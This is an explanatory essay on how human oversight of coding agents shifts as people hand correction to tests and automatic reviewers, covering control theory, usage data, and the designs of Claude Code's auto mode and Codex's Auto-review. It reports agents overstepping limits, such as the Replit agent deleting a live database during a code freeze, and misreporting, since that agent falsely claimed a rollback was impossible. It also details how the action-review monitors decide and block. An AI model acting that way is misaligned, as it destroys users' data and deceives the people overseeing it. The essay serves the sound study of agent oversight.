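# What changes for safety when humans stop correcting AI at every step

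## Feedback loops, and how coding with AI moved from chat to unattended runs

A coding agent is a language model with software tools that let it read and change files, run commands and search the web. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two widely used examples. A person gives the agent a task in ordinary words. The model picks an action, receives the result as text, and picks the next action, until it produces a final answer or a question. The main difference from a chatbot is that an agent can take dozens or hundreds of actions between human messages. A person using a chatbot reads each answer before anything else happens, but a mistake in an agent's fifth action can affect all the later ones before anyone sees it.

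People who build and study these systems disagree about how having fewer human corrections affects safety. Some want a person involved in every step. Some would leave routine correction to tests and automatic reviewers (separate models that allow or block an agent's proposed actions) because they think people do it badly. Others worry that a loop without people will steer accurately toward the wrong target. Control theory, the study of how feedback keeps a system on target, gives them a common vocabulary.

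### The parts of a loop

A room thermostat has all the parts of a feedback loop. The goal is the temperature someone sets on the dial, say 20 degrees. The sensor is a thermometer. The controller is a switch that compares the reading with the dial and turns the boiler on or off. The action is heating. If someone opens a window in January, the cold air is a disturbance. The room cools, the reading falls, and the boiler comes on without anyone having to intervene.

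If a timer replaces the thermostat and runs the boiler from six to eight every morning, the room overheats on mild days and stays cold on bitter ones, because the temperature has no influence on the boiler. A control textbook from Pearson calls a system open-loop if its controller computes the next action without measuring the output it controls, and closed-loop if it uses that measurement. The timer is open-loop because it follows a plan that no measured result changes. A closed-loop system compares the measured result with its goal and uses the difference to change its next action.

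FBSwiki's *Introduction*, part of the companion site to Karl Åström and Richard Murray's textbook on feedback, gives robustness to uncertainty as the main benefit of closing the loop. The thermostat's designer did not have to predict that someone would open the window. The site also lists drawbacks. Badly designed feedback can make a system unstable, and sensor noise affects the behaviour of the whole system. If a thermostat's thermometer is directly above a radiator, the room stays cold even though the loop works as designed.

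### Two loops around one agent

The same parts appear in a chat and in a coding agent, but different things fill them.

| Part | Thermostat | Chat | Coding agent on its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | The number on the dial | What the person has in mind | The written instruction and any tests |
| Sensor | Thermometer | The person, reading the answer | Test results, compiler messages, command output |
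| Controller | The switch | The person, choosing what to write next | The model and the software around it |
| Action | Boiler on or off | The next message, and the answer to it | A command, a file edit, a web request |
| Disturbance | An open window | A misread question, a factual mistake | A bug, a missing file, a misread instruction |

The row for the goal deserves the closest look. In a chat, the person can keep the goal in their head because they are the one comparing it with the result. An agent working on its own has to make that comparison using only what somebody wrote down.

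Suppose a developer asks an agent to make a web page load faster. The agent edits a file and runs the project's tests. One test fails, the model receives the error message, and its next edit fixes the fault. This is the machine loop, the feedback path that runs through tests, compilers, tool outputs and automatic reviewers, with no person involved. The developer then notices that the page is faster because the agent removed the search box. All the tests pass because none of them covers the search box. The developer tells the agent to put it back. This is the human loop, the feedback path that runs through a person who sees what the AI did and corrects it.

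If the developer leaves for lunch, the agent keeps correcting its work from test results, but no person is correcting it. An unattended agent is therefore still closed-loop for everything the tests measure, but open-loop for anything else the developer wanted.

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the machine loop in terms of control theory. The harness is the software around the model that feeds it context, runs its tools and decides when it stops or asks. At each step, the harness selects part of the current state and shows it to the model. The model draws an action from a probability distribution that depends on that selection. A tool returns an observation, which the harness filters and uses to update the state. On this account, the model alone is open-loop, because it has no memory between steps and no access to results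 except what the harness passes on, and the harness closes the loop. As evidence that the harness affects performance, the paper cites scores on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, where the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, reached 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. Harnesses also differ in their tools and in how they select context, so the 9.5-point gap can't be attributed to feedback alone.

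Zhang and colleagues also define a "control lag", the number of steps between the harness detecting an anomaly and the corrective signal reaching the model. This lag would be undefined for the missing search box, because the harness would never detect it.

Control engineers have long dealt with fast loops inside slow ones. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) surveys power grids, vehicles and other physical systems in which a language model acts as a slow supervisor. The model adjusts targets every few seconds or minutes, and each target stays in force until the next one arrives, while a fast conventional controller keeps the machinery stable. In unattended coding, the developer takes the supervisor's role and the agent runs the fast inner loop. The developer's last message stays in force until the next one, even if it is wrong. The parallel is imperfect because the inner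 controllers in Du and Chan's survey can have stability guarantees, and a language model has none.

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied people in charge of automated plant and vehicles, called this kind of work supervisory control. The machine runs its own loop, while a person sets its goals and checks on it from time to time. *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026) applies Sheridan's framework to programming. The researchers watched 19 developers work with coding agents, asked them to draw how they supervised the agents, and rebuilt the framework around the stages and loops they found.

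### What a person's turn contributes

When a person does step in, with a message or a click, they can point out an error, supply missing information about what they want, or forbid an action before it happens.

In a feedback loop, someone spots errors by comparing the result with the goal and reporting the difference, much as a thermostat compares a room's temperature with its setting. Tests can do some of this work, but only as far as the people who wrote them foresaw what might go wrong.

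Supplying missing information is closer to turning the dial, because the person is telling the agent what the target is. This would be rare if people wrote complete instructions at the start, but they seldom do. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis by Tang and colleagues of 11,579 sessions in two programming tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, in which developers rarely specified a task up front and refined their requests as they went. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found that the first message in a Codex thread was more than twice as likely as the fourth to request work that would take an experienced person over an hour. So agents tend to get the largest tasks when the instructions are least complete.

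A permission prompt stops the agent before it runs a command, so the developer can forbid the command instead of correcting the result later. For most edits this gains little, because the developer can reverse them. It matters more for actions that nobody can reverse. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on its models, and estimated that only 0.8% of the actions were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

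It is harder to say how often people use each power. In the same study, a model sorted 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by reason. In the largest group, 32%, people supplied "missing technical context or corrections", a category that doesn't separate new information from fixes to errors. In another 17%, people stopped an agent that was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 5% they had changed their requirements midway. Developers surveyed for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) gave a clearer account of what made them intervene. They did so mainly when the agent departed from the task's intent, scope or direction, which test suites seldom check.

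Machines can take over the three jobs to very different degrees. A test catches the errors it was written to catch, and an automatic reviewer can block actions, but neither can detect a wish the user hasn't stated. The agent can learn of it only by asking, which it sometimes does. Anthropic found that when Claude Code stopped on its own, 35% of the stops offered the user a choice between approaches and 13% asked about a vague or incomplete request.

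### A small model of error

One equation captures much of what is at stake. Let e(t) stand for the gap, at step t, between the work as it is and the work the person wanted. Then

e(t+1) = a · e(t) + w(t) − c(t)

Here w(t) is noise, the new error added at each step, and c(t) is any correction that someone or something applies. The number a is how much of the existing error carries over into the next step. If a is below 1, errors fade, as when a compiler message makes the agent fix an earlier mistake. If a is exactly 1, errors persist without growing, as when a button keeps the wrong label but nothing else is affected. If a is above 1, errors grow because later work builds on them. For example, an agent that misunderstands a database's layout early on may write twenty functions that depend on the misunderstanding.

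Suppose a = 1, the initial error is zero, the noise has mean zero and variance 1, and each correction removes half of the current error. The recurrence becomes e(t+1) = 0.5 · e(t) + w(t), and the variance V of the error follows V(t+1) = 0.25 · V(t) + 1. The variance settles at 4/3, or about 1.33, the solution of V = 0.25 · V + 1. The typical error, which is the square root of the variance, therefore levels off at about 1.15, however long the run lasts.

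Without corrections, the variance follows V(t+1) = a² · V(t) + 1. With a = 1, it rises by 1 at every step and reaches 50 after 50 steps, a typical error of about 7. With a = 1.05, it reaches about 1,270 in the same number of steps, a typical error of about 36. With a = 0.9, it levels off on its own near 5.3.

| Carry-over a | Variance when each correction removes half the error | Variance after 50 steps without correction |
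|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.19 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 50 |
| 1.05 | 1.43 | about 1,270 |

When a human corrects every step, the value of *a* hardly matters, so chat users never needed to know it. Without correction, *a* largely determines how much error accumulates, and raising it from 0.9 to 1.05 multiplies the final variance by about 240. The value of *a* for a real agent on a real task has to be measured, and it may well differ between kinds of error in the same run.

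The same equation describes the machine loop. Split the error into a part that tests can measure and a part that they cannot, and let a = 1 for both. If test results let the agent halve the measurable part at each step, its variance stays at 1.33, while the variance of the other part climbs to 50 after fifty steps. The project then passes its tests, but almost all the remaining error is in the part they cannot measure.

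The model is crude in at least two ways that bear on safety. It treats fresh errors as random, so they partly cancel, whereas a misread instruction pushes in the same direction every time. With a = 1 and no correction, a constant push of 1 per step produces an error of 50 after 50 steps, while random noise of the same strength produces only about 7. When each correction removes half the error, the constant push produces an error of 2. The model also cannot represent an action that nobody can undo, such as deleting a database with no backup, because it assumes a later c can reduce any value of e.

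### How practice changed

For most of Claude Code's history, a human approved nearly every risky step, at least formally, before the program took it. By default, the program asked for approval before running a command or modifying a file, and it still did in March 2026, when Anthropic published *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026).

Users had already begun to abandon that arrangement. In its February study, Anthropic reported that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full auto-approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Yet experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newcomers. Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise the agent. Newcomers approve each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something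 looks wrong. That is plausible, though Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may instead be bringing harder tasks, which need more human input under any method.

In these figures, a turn lasts from when Claude Code starts working until it stops, for any reason. The median turn took about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat as many new users arrived.

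Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) counted agents' actions rather than time, which is only a rough guide to how much an agent does unchecked. Across about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, a typical session had about four human prompts. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. People made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do (planning) and 20% of the decisions about how to do it (execution).

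By the summer, many users were no longer using the default. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that 25% of interactive sessions began with permission prompts bypassed, and that 62% of users had at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Anthropic's documentation for the product, *Choose a permission mode*, recommends the bypass setting only for isolated containers and virtual machines.

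From 14 August 2026, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode, in which an automatic reviewer handles permission requests instead of the user. An October update announced the same default for most Claude apps on those plans. Enterprise customers at first had to opt in. According to the documentation, auto mode is now the default for terminal and code-editor sessions on any plan from version 2.1.283. This change came later in the autumn, since Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog* dates version 2.1.277 to 18 September. Organisations and users can still choose manual approval.

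Newer data from outside the company suggest that people have mostly moved their checking from before each action to the end of a turn, rather than given it up. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions, up to September 2026, from open-source developers who had agreed to public logging. About 69% of the data came from Claude Code. The share of sessions in which the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that went into the project rose from under 20% in February to over 50% in recent months. Turns remained short. In Claude Code, the median was about 20 seconds, the 90th percentile was under a minute and a half, and the 99.9th percentile was 55 minutes. Users interrupted only 4.5% of turns, but after a turn ended they pushed back about 46% of the time, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. This rate was much the same whether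 the agent had written all of the code or only some.

The two sources conflict on whether Claude Code asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic found that it does on complex tasks. Baumann and colleagues found that it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. The studies covered different users and may have defined clarifying questions differently, so neither finding establishes how far agents can be relied on to ask for help.

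Codex use at OpenAI shows how far unattended runs can go when there are few constraints. Johnston and colleagues report that on 11 June 2026, the median OpenAI employee ran the agent for 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile the total was about 71 hours a day, which requires several agents running at once, and nearly 29% of employees ran five or more together at some point that week. Nobody can read the commands from five agents as they run. Outside the company, about two thirds of users never ran two at a time, and the median user used Codex intermittently. But the share of individual users who gave it at least one task a month that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that in May 2026, more than 70% of users gave Codex a task that would take such a person over an hour. These task lengths are a model's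 estimates of human effort, and an agent may finish far sooner.

At the far end of this range, an orchestrating program works through a queue of tasks and a person steps in only when one fails. Osmani calls this "management by exception" in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*. It works only if something detects the failure. Most developers have not gone that far. In the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* in November 2026, 57% said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

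Outside programming, teams kept agents under closer human control, at least a year earlier. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed practitioners between April and November 2025. Their main results came from 86 systems in production or pilot use, most commonly in finance, technology and corporate services. Of the 60 systems with data on this point, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. Teams set these limits deliberately, giving up capability for control. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. The only one that let its agent explore freely did so in a sandbox with strict automatic checks.

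The survey predates the change of defaults in Claude Code, so its numbers may have changed, but its explanation for them is likely to last longer. Pan and colleagues point out that code is a rare case because compilers and test suites give feedback within minutes, while most other work has no such signal. One team in the survey ran an agent that prepares requests for insurance approval, and the team learned of a mistake when money was lost or a patient's approval came late.

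## The case for keeping a person in every step

Many of the teams in Pan and colleagues' survey stopped their agents every few steps. The argument for doing so is that only the person knows the full goal, that a veto helps only if it comes before the harm, and that a person has to understand the finished work well enough to take responsibility for it.

### The goal is in the person's head

Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, quote a developer who rarely has a complete picture of what they want. If that is typical, even a careful person can't write complete instructions at the start. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) models this formally. A person begins with a few loose requirements, such as "a poem" that "includes an animal", and ends with precise ones, such as "a haiku" that "includes a tabby cat". At every turn, there are refinements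 the person hasn't thought of but would adopt if they came up. An AI can raise one by asking about it or by showing a draft that happens to satisfy it. An agent that runs for an hour without doing either spends that hour working from the loose requirements.

Records of real sessions fit this model only in part. *Programming by Chat* (Tang and colleagues, 2026) traced developers' repeated requests both to output that had strayed from what they meant and to requirements that had changed. Baumann and colleagues found that the most common kind of user corrected the agent meticulously while keeping a stable goal. Even when the agent wrote nearly all the code, these users accounted for 36.7% of sessions, against 4.6% for users who changed their goal midway. But users can have a stable goal without writing it down. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* examined episodes in which agents misread what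 developers wanted and traced 44.10% of them to a gap in the request. In one, the developer asked for pagination, meaning page-by-page navigation, and the agent built infinite scrolling.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how gaps in instructions affect AI performance. They took 48 computer tasks with complete instructions and created versions in which the goal, context or constraints were vague or missing. Five models in four harnesses attempted every version, for a total of 20,160 runs. The evaluators always scored the work against the complete instructions.

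| What the instructions left out | Completed the task | Kept to the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| The goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| The context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| The constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

A missing goal usually leaves the work unfinished, which the user will notice. A missing constraint is more dangerous, because the agent finishes just as often but breaks a rule on the way. Users also can't count on the agent to ask about what is missing. In three of the four harnesses, agents asked for clarification in only about one in ten runs with incomplete or vague instructions. Huang and colleagues estimated that if every request for clarification had received a full answer, success would have risen from 12.5% to 36.6% with the goal missing, but would have reached only 3.2% with the constraints missing.

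The zero in the last row should be interpreted carefully because the agents were breaking rules that nobody had told them. When the instructions included the rules, the agents almost always followed them. Huang and colleagues therefore advise users to state the permitted operations and data access before anything else. This is good advice, but it helps only with rules a person thinks of in advance. Someone who sees what the agent is about to do may remember a rule they would never have thought to write down.

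### A veto has to come before the action

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) makes the general argument for keeping human control. It ranks systems by how much the model decides and how much people still decide.

| Level | What the model decides | What people still control |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | Everything |
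| Router | Which path the program takes | How each function works |
| Tool call | How to run a function, including its inputs | Which functions run |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next, and whether to continue | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | Nothing |

"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" argues that "the more control a user cedes to an AI agent ..." It bases this conclusion on how 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, fare as autonomy grows. A mistake by a simple processor only produces a false statement. If the model chooses tools, the same mistake can lead it to select the wrong one, and in a multi-step agent one mistake can lead to others. On safety, the paper argues that operations that look harmless individually can combine to do damage, and that guardrails cover only what people foresaw. Security changes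 most at the top level of autonomy, where an agent writes and runs its own code and can open breaches that nobody anticipated. At lower levels, developers control what code the agent can use and can, for example, block contact with outside parties.

Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and found the error. The researchers conclude that people need to be able to say "no" when a system departs from human goals.

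Mitchell and colleagues base their argument on product descriptions and earlier research, and did not measure harm at each level of autonomy. They also accept that some benefits, such as the help an agent can give, grow with autonomy. Their paper defines full autonomy in two ways, which makes coding agents hard to classify. In the table, any agent that writes and runs code is fully autonomous, even if a developer approves every command. Elsewhere, the paper reserves the term for systems that do so "beyond predefined constraints". By that definition, a coding agent in a locked-down container is semi-autonomous, which is the kind of system Mitchell and colleagues favour.

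In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) turned off confirmation prompts and gave agents 69 kinds of routine operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches or rolling back a release, with each request worded 32 ways. Depending on the model and harness, agents touched the wrong object or did more than the task required in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, or 27% to 46% of all runs. Among runs with an action, 67.9% were safe and successful when the request named one exact target, compared with 8.6% when it described the target most vaguely.

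The agents were also hardly more cautious when a mistake would do more damage. They acted in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared or production systems, so their own caution is a poor substitute for a human veto. The models were mostly small, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini, and many prompts were deliberately vague, so these rates don't predict how often a stronger agent would overstep in ordinary use.

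An incident in July 2025 shows what can happen when no person can veto an agent's actions. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people in the software business, was building an app with an agent from Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. By SaaStr's account, Lemkin's side had repeated the instruction many times, including eleven warnings in capital letters. After some database queries came back empty, the agent deleted 1,206 executive records and more than 1,190 company profiles from the live database. It then falsely told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually.

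Of the three things a person's turn can contribute, Lemkin lacked only the veto. He had already supplied the information, and the error could still be corrected afterwards because the data was recoverable. He had told the agent not to make changes, but nothing made it stop for permission before it ran the commands. SaaStr says that enforcing a true freeze was "simply impossible within Replit's architecture". SaaStr also describes more than 100 hours of building by chat, so a person can take part in a long conversation with an agent and still have no power to block what it does.

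SaaStr's team had not realised that the development version and the live app shared one database. Replit's main remedy was to separate the two and confine the agent to the development side by default, rather than to add more approvals. According to Replit's documentation, later development changes no longer directly modify live data. This protects the data even if nobody is watching, though SaaStr notes that Replit's changes still don't enforce a code freeze.

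Ji and colleagues describe a 2026 case in which information was also missing. An agent at PocketOS, which provides software that car-rental businesses rely on, was reportedly working on a task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. The instruction did not confine the agent to that copy, and the agent deleted the production database along with its volume-level backups.

### Someone has to understand the result

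Ververs and colleagues found that humans remained firmly accountable for software in both 2025 and 2026, even as agents took on much more of the work. They studied the writing of four accomplished early adopters, including the programmer Armin Ronacher, who has since described how hard it is to answer for code that an agent wrote unattended.

*The Coming Loop* (Ronacher, 2026) opens with a remark by Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code: "My job is to write loops." Cherny means an outer loop in which the harness, rather than a person, decides whether the agent has finished and sends it back to work if not. Ronacher has had little success with this method on code Ronacher cares about, and wants to be able to explain what a system does without first asking a machine.

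In Ronacher's experience, models respond to each failure by adding a local defence, such as a fallback for malformed data, when the better fix is to make malformed data impossible to write. One unnecessary fallback does little harm, but an outer loop adds another on each pass, making the program harder to understand while it appears more robust. Ronacher judged that code from agents working alone for thirty minutes or more was worse than code the same kind of tool had produced the previous autumn, when people were more involved.

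This is one programmer's judgement from June 2026, and it is partly a matter of taste. Ronacher also reports that loops work "astonishingly well" for some jobs, such as translating a program into another language, searching for a faster version or scanning for security flaws. In those cases people can check the result mechanically, or don't intend to keep the code.

*The Oversight Fallacy*, a report by Passi and Singh that the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026, explains more generally why understanding is hard. An agent turns a goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and either step can go wrong, so Passi and Singh treat failure as a normal part of how agents work. Better agents will fail less often, but their users may become complacent and find the remaining failures harder to notice.

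Their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory produced a good example. Researchers asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The accepted method is to average the values for each fly and then average across the flies, but the agent used one fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the answer passed the automatic check. The lead researcher called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The team found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

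Passi and Singh argue that people can oversee an agent only if they know what it can and can't do, and can observe its actions, control it, and intervene in time. Builders tend to concentrate on intervention, because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work. A person who gets the prompt without the account may become what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone blamed for a failure they had little power to prevent. The fieldwork can't establish how common this is, but it weakens any case for human control that assumes adding a person to the process is enough.

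### Every step, or only some?

None of these writers asks for approval of every step. Mitchell and colleagues make the weaker demand that humans always keep some control. Passi and Singh concede that agents would lose much of their practical value if users had to review each action, and call instead for deliberately building in points where people can inspect or stop the work. Ronacher usually steers the agent as it works and reviews the code when the agent reports that it is done. Ji and colleagues would keep a person involved in changes to shared systems such as deployment and traffic control, but consider full autonomy reasonable for tasks that affect a single contained object.

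The best argument for keeping a person in every step is that otherwise someone or something must choose which steps a person sees, and may choose badly. The agent is a poor choice because the possible damage had little effect on its behaviour in Ji and colleagues' tests. A filter that checks one action at a time would miss the harmless-looking operations that Mitchell and colleagues expect to combine into harm. But a developer who approves one command at a time can easily miss the same combination.

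Underspecified goals don't require approval of every command either. Clicking "allow" gives an agent almost no information about what the person wants. If *DiscoverLLM* is right, people refine their wishes when they see a draft or answer a question about what they want, and a request for permission to list the files in a folder provides neither. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) found that interaction improved performance on underspecified programming tasks by up to 74%, but in *Asking What Matters* (2026) performance often levelled off or declined as agents asked more questions.

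Opponents of step-by-step control reply that people can't keep up anyway. Passi and Singh themselves give an example, in which a system of five cooperating agents had to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take a person half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. Monitoring in real time is even harder, because the plan can change while the person is reading. The example shows that reviewing every step is impractical for long runs, though it doesn't show how much people catch when they do.

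If so, the argument for a veto is barely weakened. Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of agent actions are irreversible would mean about one in a run of 100, and a person can give one decision proper attention. Something other than the agent's own caution has to identify that action before it runs. The category also has to be wider than "irreversible", since Lemkin's data turned out to be recoverable and the agent should still have stopped. Unstated goals are also still a reason for agents to show drafts and ask questions before they build on a guess. Most misunderstandings can wait until then to be corrected. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* found that 90.50% of the episodes it identified led to extra effort and lost trust for developers rather than irreversible damage.

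The argument from understanding is the hardest to reconcile with speed. A developer can't learn how a program works by approving one action in a hundred. Either the agent works slowly enough for someone to follow, or people take responsibility for code they don't understand. Ronacher would accept the slower pace for code that has to last, but expects the choice to get harder as competitors use loops to build faster and attackers use them to search for flaws.

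## The case for handing routine correction to tests and automatic reviewers

Ronacher would slow the agent down until a person can follow it. *Cybernetics and the “human-on-the-loop” in agentic coding*, an essay on the website of the software consultancy Thoughtworks, instead recommends putting people "on the loop" so that they don't hold the agents up. People would set objectives and rules and deal with exceptions, while agents and tests correct individual changes.

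Compilers and tests already catch some of the faults that people would otherwise have to find. Since the spring of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have also offered a second model that decides whether an action may go ahead.

### Faster feedback from tests and the harness

Thoughtworks bases its argument on the law of requisite variety, which the cyberneticist Ross Ashby formulated. A system's variety measures how many distinguishable states it can be in, and a controller can cancel only as much variety as it has itself. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, write the law as

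V(E′) ≥ V(E) − V(R)

where V is the logarithm of the number of states, E is the system, R is the controller, and E′ is the system's output once the controller has acted.

Suppose an agent's change can leave a program in 1,024 distinguishable states, which is 10 bits of variety. A person who can only click "allow" or "deny" has one bit, so at least nine bits, or 512 states, remain beyond their control. A suite of 40 tests can return about a trillion different patterns of passes and failures, and the agent can respond to each with a different edit. But Ashby's law of requisite variety only sets the minimum variety needed for control. Forty tests of a login page exceed that minimum but can't detect a missing search box.

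A Thoughtworks essay suggests two ways for people to keep up. They can filter what reaches them, for example by replacing 200 daily logs with an alert that appears only when the success rate falls below 98%. They can also write guidance that affects the whole code base, such as a file of design principles that every agent reads. Since filters can hide problems, a developer in one example also reviews three randomly chosen complex changes in depth each week. One of these changes passes every test but uses a data structure that will be too slow once the system grows. The examples are invented, and the essay gives no data on how well this approach works for teams.

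Wang and colleagues treat test results as the feedback signal, but an agent may receive a failed test result and carry on with its previous plan, which they call "feedback blindness". They propose that the harness reject any edit after a failed test unless the agent has first identified the failing test, its cause and a planned fix.

The position paper also predicts that agents will lose sight of the original specification over hundreds of edits as they focus on getting the current piece to compile. Every 20 to 50 steps, the harness would restate the goal and list what is finished, what is pending and which checks are failing. If the same checks still fail after several restatements in a row, the harness would reformulate the goal or call a person instead of sending the agent back to try again. With a restatement every 30 steps and a limit of three without improvement, a stuck agent would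 work for about 90 more steps before anyone heard about it. The range of 20 to 50 steps is a proposal, not a measured optimum.

Some experimental evidence suggests that better feedback helps. Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three harnesses on 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice for each combination. The minimal harness had no retries, checks or recovery from errors. The improved one compressed the context, simplified the tools and retried failed calls. The full one also checked itself at every step, checked for drift every five steps, detected repeated actions, and could roll back to any of the last ten states.

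| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Going from the minimal to the full harness raised the average score by ten points without any human correction, while changing the model within one harness moved scores by at most five. Based on the logs, Zhang and colleagues attribute the second part of the gain mainly to checking and recovery. That part was 9 points for GLM-5.1 and 1.5 for Kimi K2.6, but the difference could easily be noise with so few tasks.

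Stronger models may need less of this help. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code on 45 hard tasks. The researchers removed the file-editing tools, then the shell through which an agent normally runs tests, and finally switched to a year-old release of Claude Code. In every setting, the number of tasks passed differed from the normal runs by at most one. With the old release, the model passed 34 of the 45 tasks, with a 95% interval of 61% to 86%, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. The pass rate also doesn't show whether the agent damaged anything along the way, which permission decisions are meant to prevent.

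### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic designed auto mode mainly for people who would otherwise turn permission prompts off. Anthropic tuned the automatic reviewer to catch overeager agents that understand the goal but go beyond what the user authorised, and agents that make mistakes about what an action will affect, such as treating a shared resource as their own.

In one example from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel versions of the code. The agent listed the branches on the remote server, picked out those that matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

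Auto mode skips review for a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, including those for listing and reading. Users can add their own rules for what to allow, but auto mode suspends very broad ones, such as a rule that permits any Python command. Edits to files inside the project directory also skip the reviewer, because people can inspect and reverse them through version control.

The delete command goes to the reviewer, which Anthropic calls a classifier. The classifier also checks other shell commands, web requests, calls to external tools, file operations outside the project and the launch of any subagent (a helper that the main agent gives part of the task). It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. It also removes tool outputs, which might contain hostile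 instructions from a web page or file. A separate probe scans these outputs for attempts to hijack the agent.

Because the classifier doesn't see some of the text, it can't distinguish a job name the agent looked up from one it made up when the agent tries to cancel a job the user never named. Anthropic tried including the missing text, but performance on its overeager cases got worse. It has since supplied some specific facts instead. According to its August announcement, the classifier now receives the state of the repository before a command that could discard unsaved work, and checks whether the destination of an upload is public or private.

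The classifier works in two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is instructed to err towards blocking. The second reasons through the same material, but only if the first flags the action. The prompt tells the classifier to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorise a mass deletion, and the classifier should block the command.

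When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If a script started the run and nobody is there to ask, Claude Code ends the process.

Some decisions don't depend on the classifier's judgement. Anthropic's documentation lists actions that no permission mode approves automatically, including deletions of critical system paths and the use of any tool that the user has put under an explicit "ask" rule.

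### OpenAI's review at the sandbox boundary

Codex's Auto-review starts with a sandbox, an enforced limit on which files an agent can change and whether it can use the network. The agent works without review inside those limits. When it asks to cross them, a separate Codex agent decides instead of the user, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026). The main agent has a reason to treat the boundary as an obstacle because its job is to finish the task, whereas the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run.

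OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation describes a reviewer with more context than Anthropic's. It receives tool outputs and the agent's visible updates, and can make read-only checks, though it rarely does. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry, but the reviewer still checks the retry and can refuse again if policy forbids the action.

| | Claude Code's auto mode | Codex's Auto-review |
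|---|---|---|
| Goes to the reviewer | Shell commands, web requests, external tools, subagents, file operations outside the project | Requests to cross the sandbox boundary |
| Skips review | Reading, searching, edits inside the project | Anything the sandbox already permits |
| Reviewer receives | User messages, tool calls, some facts about the repository | User messages, visible updates, tool calls and their outputs |
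| Reviewer doesn't receive | The agent's explanations, most tool outputs | Hidden reasoning |
| Limit on repeated denials | 3 in a row or 20 in a session | 3 in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews |

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the denials, and stopped and asked the user after the other three. Under manual approval, the same work would have interrupted someone 720 times.

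In the snapshot, nearly 93% of the actions needed no judgement from anyone, because the sandbox had already limited what they could reach. The snapshot measures convenience, and can't show how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes.

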